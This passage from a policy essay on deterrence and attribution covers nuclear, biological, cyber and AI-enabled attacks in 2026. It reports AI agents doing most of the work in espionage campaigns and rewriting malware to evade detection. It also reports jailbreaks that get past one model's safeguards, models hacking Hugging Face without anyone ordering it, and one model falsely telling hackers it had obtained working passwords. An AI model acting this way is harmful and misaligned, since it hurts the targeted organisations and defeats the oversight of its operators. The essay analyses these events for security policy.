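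Better forensics can weaken deterrence. Suppose a state punishes a suspect whenever it is at least 75 per cent sure of their guilt, and its evidence always makes it 80 per cent sure. In 100 such cases it punishes 80 attackers and 20 innocent parties. A new technique then makes it certain of guilt in half the cases but only 60 per cent sure in the rest. The state now punishes the suspects in the 50 certain cases and lets 30 attackers go. It no longer punishes anyone innocent, but an attacker's chance of punishment has fallen from 100 per cent to about 63 per cent.

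Baliga and colleagues find that a state can deter more attacks by committing in advance to a policy of responding more harshly to some kinds of attack, but perhaps less harshly when the attacker's identity is especially doubtful. Their model assumes that attackers understand the policy and weigh the odds correctly. That is a strong assumption for secret services, which have to guess what evidence their rivals hold.

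### Missiles and smuggled bombs

Long-range missiles raise few of these problems. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within moments, and Chyba expects a missile's point of origin to usually identify the attacker. A missile fired from a submarine in the open ocean would be harder to trace, but only a few states have such submarines.

A bomb smuggled in by ship or truck would give no such warning. Investigators would have to collect the debris, which can reveal whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and some details of its design. The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 from radioactive particles that an aircraft collected days later. To identify the source of a smuggled bomb, investigators would also need records or samples from the suspects' programmes to compare with the debris. Even a perfect match would identify only the state that made the material,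 and thieves might have stolen it.

Nuclear attacks are easier to attribute because only about nine states have nuclear weapons. A government that smuggled a bomb into a rival's city would be risking its survival on the chance that investigators could not identify it among them. The victim might also retaliate without waiting for laboratory proof. Doubt about attribution can cause deterrence to fail without preventing retaliation. Chyba warns that an attacker may strike because it expects to stay hidden, and that the victim may then respond with nuclear weapons because it has identified the attacker or has other grounds for blaming a particular state.

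### Telling an attack from an outbreak

The first difficulty with biological weapons is recognising that an attack has taken place. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials initially blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Officials learned of the attack about a year later, after the guru accused his former aides and investigators found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

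An accident can look like an attack or a natural outbreak, as the long dispute over the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk showed. American intelligence agencies still disagreed in early 2025 about whether COVID-19 had come from infected animals or a laboratory accident. When a disease takes days to cause symptoms and travellers spread it between countries, investigators have few clues to where somebody released it.

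The anthrax letters of 2001 were an easier case because the outbreak was clearly deliberate. Someone posted anthrax powder to journalists and two US senators in September and October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters praised Allah, and some officials and commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research.

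The FBI then took almost seven years to settle on a culprit. It spent much of that time investigating the scientist Steven Hatfill, whom the government cleared in 2008 after agreeing to a $5.8 million settlement. Investigators eventually traced the bacteria to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

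Later reviews found the science weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, though it was consistent with the flask. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and measured their uncertainty. The case against Ivins also relied on his behaviour and working hours, which investigators could examine because he worked in an American laboratory. They would have had far less access to a suspect in a foreign military institute.

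### How investigators trace hackers

Hackers can route a cyberattack through rented or hijacked computers in several countries, so identifying the last machine in the chain proves little about who launched it. In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy secretary of defense, contrasted computer viruses with missiles, which come with a "return address". Rid and Buchanan (2014) argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that it was out of date to see cyberattacks as almost impossible to trace, as many people once had. They treat attribution as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty, in which technical evidence is only one part.

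Investigators usually begin with what the hackers left behind. Groups reuse servers and software to save money, so investigators can link one operation to another. Researchers were reasonably sure that the people behind Stuxnet had also written Duqu, a spying program, because the two programs shared code that was not widely available. The hours hackers work can also help identify them. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors said the officers' control servers had run on Shanghai office hours and shut down for lunch.

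Hackers can fake office hours and plant foreign words in their code, so their mistakes are often better evidence of who they are. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used website registration records to trace a hacker who called himself "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. An online photo album with a folder labelled "office" showed military hats and a distinctive building, which the researcher matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

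The strongest attributions combine this evidence with spying. Moonlight Maze, a large theft of American military and scientific data, was discovered in 1998. FBI investigators were overwhelmed at first. Defence officials then added human sources, intercepted messages and past satellite images, which they checked to see whether communications equipment had recently been installed at suspect buildings. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

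Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution improves as the stakes rise, because governments devote more people, time and political effort to investigating a damaging attack. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that an ambitious attack on a well-protected target also requires more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake. Stuxnet, for instance, required detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably a set of them for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

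This argument has held up fairly well for large attacks, but published cases make attribution look easier than it is because they leave out operations that nobody detected. Attribution is also easier for powerful states. Rid and Buchanan think only states have wide enough sources to identify the most sophisticated attackers with great certainty. A small country may have to take an ally's word. Investigations also take time, and a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis may have to act before its investigators have finished.

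### Knowing without responding

In several well-known cases, the United States eventually named the culprit but responded mildly.

| Attack | Time until the US government's formal public accusation | Main American response |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | Under a month | Sanctions on North Korea |
| Democratic National Committee, made public in June 2016 | Nearly four months | Sanctions and the expulsion of 35 Russian officials |
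| NotPetya, June 2017 | Nearly eight months | Sanctions on Russia |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Two years and eight months | Criminal charges against Russian officers |

These delays are longer than identification took, since governments often know more than they announce. Anonymous American officials told reporters about Russia's role in the Olympics attack within about two weeks.

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. Early in 2018 the Trump administration indicated that it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, yet it punished Russia for NotPetya with sanctions. In the formula, p was high but C was low, so better forensics could have added little to the expected penalty.

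Governments have several reasons for restraint. Publishing convincing evidence may expose its source, and a government that spies on its rivals' networks may not want to set a precedent of harsh punishment. A response may start a wider conflict. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire and Hamas was much weaker.

A victim that identifies its attacker may still not know what the attacker deserves to be punished for. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* points out that cyberattacks work indirectly and that one operation can serve several purposes, which makes culpability hard to judge. Deterrence, however, calls for a timely, clear and proportionate response. States can blur their responsibility further by delegating the work to criminals or contractors, the problem that *Honing Cyber Attribution* addresses. A victim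 may then know who carried out the attack but be unable to show that a government ordered it.

Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that states might lose their fear of being caught if those who were caught faced few consequences, which would make identification matter less. Staying anonymous is harder for an attacker that wants a concession than for a saboteur that only wants to break something, because the attacker has to tell the victim what it is demanding, and the demand narrows the list of suspects.

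### Intrusions run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that they targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

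SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". But Anthropic's account gave no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and independent security researchers complained that it also left out the technical traces they needed to check the story. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that such studies were dubious and served to frighten governments into regulating open models. Most of this criticism concerned how much the AI had done alone, not China's role. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, so it may well have had good evidence for both claims, but outsiders had to trust a company with a commercial interest in how people saw its models.

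Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases in more detail. One group attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole designs from makers of drone parts. Whenever security software recognised its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until they escaped detection. Anthropic connected the group to Russian state espionage through its methods, its targets and a Russian-speaking operator who used the name "JackPoterz". It said this matched public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments regard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This time Anthropic also published technical indicators that other investigators could look for. The evidence is better than in the 2025 case, though a careful impostor could copy a known group's methods and targets.

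In another case, Anthropic traced an operation against about 50 organisations to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but all its hands-on intrusions were against victims in China. Identifying the students therefore did not establish whether they worked for the state, a future employer or themselves.

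A few years earlier, investigators might have taken the scale of this operation as a sign of state backing. They had treated sophistication as a mark of state hackers for decades, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Suppose a tenth of intrusions come from states, and skilled work is 20 times as likely in a state operation as in any other. A skilled intrusion then has a 69 per cent chance of being a state's work. If AI reduces that ratio to two, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and similarly found that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest. The most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI to do the work.

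AI is likely to weaken some kinds of evidence much more than others:

| Evidence | Likely effect of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Much weaker, since one person can run what used to need a team |
| Working hours | Weaker, since agents continue while their owners sleep |
| Code and language | Weaker, since a model can write new code and fluent text in many languages |
| Servers | Somewhat weaker, since agents can set up replacements quickly |
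| Choice of targets | Still useful, since people usually choose them |
| Mistakes and human sources | Still strong, since people still boast, reuse names and talk to one another |

Criminals who use capable AI still make familiar mistakes. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a French-speaking thief built a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords, but he exposed the address of his own server. Attacks like Stuxnet would still need testing equipment and secret knowledge of the target, which a model cannot supply by itself.

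### Stolen accounts, downloaded models and AI investigators

AI companies can identify some attackers because they keep records of how people use their models. Hackers can make this harder by stealing an API key, a code that lets software use a model at the owner's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used stolen keys to attack European political parties and media, so his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. He gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic worked out that he was a single person and found some of his servers, but does not name him in its account of the attacks.

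A state could also frame a rival by stealing keys from a company in that country. This should not fool a careful investigator for long, because stolen keys are now common enough that an account's owner is only a starting point. It might still mislead a government that has only hours to decide how to respond in a crisis.

An attacker that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips leaves no records with an AI company. Investigators would then have to rely on traces in the victim's network, the attacker's servers and ordinary spying, as they did before AI. Many hackers also use the same free tools to direct their AI agents, which makes one group's attacks look much like another's. Most of what Anthropic knows about AI-run attacks comes from people who used its service, so its cases are probably weak evidence about the most careful states.

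AI also helps investigators. Anthropic mapped the 2025 campaign in ten days and used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Rid and Buchanan had named shortages of skill and time among the main limits on attribution, and AI should ease both. But it helps most with the technical question of how an attack worked, while establishing who ordered it may depend on an informer or an intercepted call.

AI could also make investigators overconfident. During the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes told the hackers it had obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. A similar error in an investigation could lead investigators to blame an innocent country. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, add in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an attacker could use AI to produce disinformation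 about who was responsible. They also worry that AI could help create biological weapons that act after a long delay. They contrast these threats with a nuclear attack, which nobody could expect to get away with.

### When nobody ordered the attack

In all these cases, people told the AI what to attack. But when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had intended it. Identifying the computers used in such an attack does not settle who should answer for it. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* gives the usual question as "Who (or what) is responsible?" and notes that states are usually held accountable for what comes from within their borders, with important exceptions.

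Holding an owner responsible can still prevent accidents by giving it a reason to take care. Suppose an incident would bring a penalty of 100, and safeguards costing 3 a year would cut the annual chance of an incident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If victims always identify the owner and respond, the safeguards save 4 a year in expected penalties and are worth buying. If victims identify the owner only half the time, the safeguards save 2 a year, which is less than they cost.

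The harder problem is deciding whether to believe that an attack was an accident. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and be told that nobody had ordered it. If states accepted such assurances, any of them could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, and perhaps would have a reason to keep their agents' instructions vague. But a state that rejected them could end up retaliating for a mistake. Complete records of the model's instructions and actions could help show whether anyone ordered the attack, but like inspections they might expose secrets, and the ministry would have to trust that nobody had altered them.

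Even an honest owner might have lost the ability to stop its system. Generous and colleagues argue that threats may have no effect on a powerful AI outside human control, because it may not share the fears that make people and governments back down. Punishing the owner could make other owners more careful, but the victim would still have to find and shut down the system's copies.

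## Cheap copying, and whether defence can replace deterrence

Threats of punishment work best when few states hold a weapon and each has a lot to lose. If n states hold it, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might fight, so nine nuclear states form 36 pairs and fifty would form 1,225. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but every new holder adds warning systems that can fail and officers who can misread them. In the table, each holder has an invented 0.1 per cent chance per year of using the weapon by accident or without authority, and these chances are assumed to be independent.

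| Holders | Pairs | Chance of at least one such use in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 63% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92% |

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons might even help. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that new nuclear states would be about as cautious as the old ones, because a government needs no special wisdom to see how badly a nuclear war would hurt it. Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear accidents and false alarms, that armed forces make dangerous mistakes even when their leaders are cautious. Both can be right, because Waltz was writing about deliberate attacks and Sagan about mistakes.

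Waltz's argument applies only to weapons holders that have cities to lose. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which believed the end of the world was near, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan later executed the sect's leaders, but the risk of execution had not deterred them.

### "Easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which almost anyone could hold such a weapon. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. A bomb turned out to need materials that only a large industrial programme can make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the energy had been easy to release, say by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

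If Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and electricity, he could have kept quiet, but somebody else would have found the same method. Governments could hardly have banned all three. If one adult in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world with 6 billion adults contains 6,000 such people. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter anyone who expected to die in the explosion.

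Bostrom concludes that civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery without far stronger global governance and policing that could stop nearly anyone before they acted. As an example of such policing, he describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't claim that the real world is this fragile, and he accepts that other considerations count against the system.

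In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that research on governance finds both advantages and problems in having more of it, and that anyone looking for new advantages should look equally hard for new problems. One obvious danger is that whoever ran the system could use it against their opponents, with no free country left to resist.

Even if the software flagged 99 per cent of the 6,000 dangerous people and only one innocent adult in 10,000, it would still flag about 600,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for every dangerous person it caught. The system would also have gaps unless every government joined it, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree even between themselves on how often to inspect suspected nuclear tests.

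No real weapon is as easy to make as the one Bostrom imagines. How close a technology comes depends largely on how much it costs to copy once someone has built the first one.

### The first copy and the next

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because fissile material is expensive, even though much of the knowledge needed to build them is public. The Manhattan Project spent over four-fifths of its roughly $2 billion producing it, and about 4 per cent at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design.

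Stolen plans helped some states, but those states still had to build the factories. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan then needed roughly a decade before it could build a bomb. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, which never got a plant working and gave up in 2003.

A biological agent can reproduce itself, but the skill to handle it spreads less easily. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that scientific papers leave out much of the hands-on knowledge needed to make an experiment work, which people usually learn by working with someone who already has it. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, yet its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

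An exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, may take months to develop but is free to copy. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published one that the US National Security Agency had developed. North Korean hackers used it in May in WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, and Russia used it in June in NotPetya. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

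| Technology | Cost of the first | Cost of another | Main obstacle to copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High | Fissile material |
| Biological weapons | High | Low for an experienced team, high for a new one | Hands-on skill |
| Cyber exploits | Moderate to high | Almost nothing | Getting a copy before defenders fix the flaw |
| Molecular manufacturing, as predicted | Very high | Raw materials and energy | Getting a first machine |
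| Frontier AI | Very high | Almost nothing | Secrecy of the weights, and chips to run them |

Frontier AI is expensive to develop, like a nuclear weapon, but cheap to copy, like a software exploit. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, running 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days, enough for about 10^26 operations, would cost roughly $140 million before salaries and failed experiments. The resulting model is stored as a file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which would take up about 3 terabytes at one byte each. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes under seven hours to send over a gigabit connection.

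Running the copy is more expensive. Just holding 3 terabytes in memory takes at least 38 H100s, or about $76 an hour at the same price. A criminal gang could afford that for a while, but a state that wanted millions of AI workers would need large data centres, however it got the model. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* thinks chip shortages are one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since other firms can then serve users the developer lacks the chips to serve. Copying therefore spreads a skill such as hacking much faster than it spreads the capacity to automate an economy.

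### How far behind the copies are

The usual measure of AI's spread is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

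Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combines many tests into a single index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task each kind of model can complete. Two measures cover only hacking, one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

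| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, models from spring and June 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation comes from the tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

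AISI also found a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short hacking problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

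All these estimates start from the release of a closed model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government with access to unreleased models could therefore be further ahead of everyone else than the table shows.

An average lag is also a poor predictor of the lag in a particular skill. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. In one of the tests, the model had to build a complete attack from a known flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

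But about a month later, in August, another Chinese company, Zhipu, released GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to do this at a sophisticated level, only in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

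### Imitation, theft and filtering

A developer can catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the poor hacking scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 give the accusation some support. A model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking if Claude mostly refused to help with it. But the scores are weak evidence, because Moonshot might equally have put less work into hacking.

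Distillation requires access to the original model, so a laboratory can prevent it by keeping the model to itself. This does not prevent theft, which involves no lag because the thief gets the finished model. The thief can also train away its safeguards, and pays only for the chips to run it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They judged that protection against the most capable states would take several more years of heavy investment. The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. If the computers holding a 3-terabyte model can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 300 days to copy it over the network. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025, but these don't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

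Developers can also try to publish a model without its most dangerous skills. Moonshot removed hacking material from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent.

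How much those 9.5 points matter depends on the attack. They hardly matter if an attacker needs only one success among many targets. But if an attack needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each independently and at the rate in the test, the filtered model completes 12 per cent of attacks and the unfiltered one 37 per cent.

But Kimi K3 had scored only 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training in its final stage. The hacking score rose by 48 points even though the company had removed the hacking material. Finding a flaw in a program is close to understanding it, so it may be impossible to teach a model to write excellent code without also making it a capable hacker. Anyone with the weights can also restore the missing material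 through further training.

Governments have begun to treat this as an export problem. Baptista reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. Such rules might slow the next release, but they can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### When more investment favours the defender

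If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, much depends on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the answer can change as both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, further investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

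A defending army with too few soldiers to cover its border leaves gaps. If both armies grow a little, the invader has more troops to send through them. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further growth in both armies helps the invader much less.

A simplified version of the software case shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them, so each independently finds any given flaw with probability f. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds in time, the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which is 100f(1 − f) on average. If the defender fixes only a share s of its finds in time, the average rises to 100f(1 − sf).

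| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw, and later help the defender, who by then has found nearly every flaw. In the last column, they never start to help the defender. Under these formulas, more effort on both sides begins to favour the defender only if s is above one half, so AI that is very good at finding flaws could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how fast people install updates. AI also now writes a great deal of new code, which brings new flaws.

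Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technologies shift the balance between attack and defence much. His evidence includes a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear trend over centuries of enormous technical change. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure that balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, gave attackers an overwhelming advantage over cities, yet have killed almost nobody in war since 1945, because their owners were deterred or lucky. Tabarrok's graph is somewhat reassuring about the past, but the record it shows depends partly on the kind of deterrence that cheap copying undermines.

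### Software defence in 2026

The year 2026 is the first large test of whether AI helps software's defenders or its attackers more. Defenders had a head start because Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

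Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the public record passed 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

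Large companies can fix flaws quickly. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any previous full year. Much other software depends on a few volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent were therefore fixed, far below the half that the simple model requires. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the reports were recent and some fixes may not have reached the ledger.

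Publishing a fix for a flaw can reveal the flaw to attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to its Firefox browser, which has some 200 million users, before those users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from those changes to the original flaws. It produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each, and loading a web page was enough to make a user a victim. A gap of a few days between publishing a fix and delivering it used to be tolerable because few attackers could exploit the flaw in time.

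Attacks rose sharply in the autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, though one supplier's failure can also expose many companies and produce many reports at once.

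The British centre added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defence was therefore possible, but many victims had not put it in place. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes security teams under great strain in what some people were calling "Black October". He sees the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system is working, but expects the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

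Open models also help some defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that criminals can change their methods in a week, but a hospital can't. The figures from 2026 support both views, since Microsoft's customers probably fared better that autumn than hospitals did.

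Software defences can keep losses bearable well before they are strong enough to deter attackers. An attempt is worth making if its chance of success times the gain exceeds its cost. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attacks costs about $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with the weaker open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the prize is $10,000 and computing is the only cost, a defence must hold the chance of success below 0.85 per cent to make an attempt with the Claude model unprofitable, and below 0.012 per cent for one with DeepSeek.

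Unlike most military defences, a fix to widely used software protects a country's rivals as well as its own citizens, so rivals have no reason to fear it. But each fix may also disable an exploit that the government's own hackers were saving.

### Biological defence

Biological defence is slower than software defence, and it also has to be much more reliable because a single failure can start a pandemic. Stopping 99.9 per cent of attacks is not nearly enough against that risk, though it is excellent when the worst attack costs a company a month's profit.

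Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later. Vaccine developers have since aimed to do this in 100 days. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach about 2 million cases in that time. Factories would then still have to make the vaccine, and nurses would have to inject it, dose by dose. A pathogen copies itself and a vaccine does not, whereas in software a fix can be copied as cheaply as an attack.

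The main protection so far has been that few people have both the skill and the wish to cause a pandemic. AI might weaken this protection by supplying the skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts working without AI.

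In a trial of laboratory work, however, novices with access to AI models were no more likely to finish the core tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices harmless tasks in a real laboratory that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

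Numbers that small can't rule out a useful effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a project needs five difficult steps, making success at each step 1.4 times as likely would make complete success more than five times as likely, although the trial found no effect near that size. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is good evidence that hands-on skill was still a barrier then but weak evidence that it is one now. It also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state programme, which already have the skill that the novices lacked.

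A defender can also look for a bottleneck like the one fissile material creates for nuclear weapons. One candidate is DNA made to order, since many of the companies that make it screen their customers' requests. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. They warned the suppliers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The fix could be copied as quickly and cheaply as any other software update, but it protects only against people who order from a company that screens.

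Other defences work without anyone knowing which disease is coming. Stockpiled masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses would slow an outbreak while vaccine makers developed a vaccine, and would also help against ordinary infections. These measures are unlikely to alarm a rival, whereas a state that suddenly vaccinated its army against one rare disease might seem to be preparing to spread it.

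## Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

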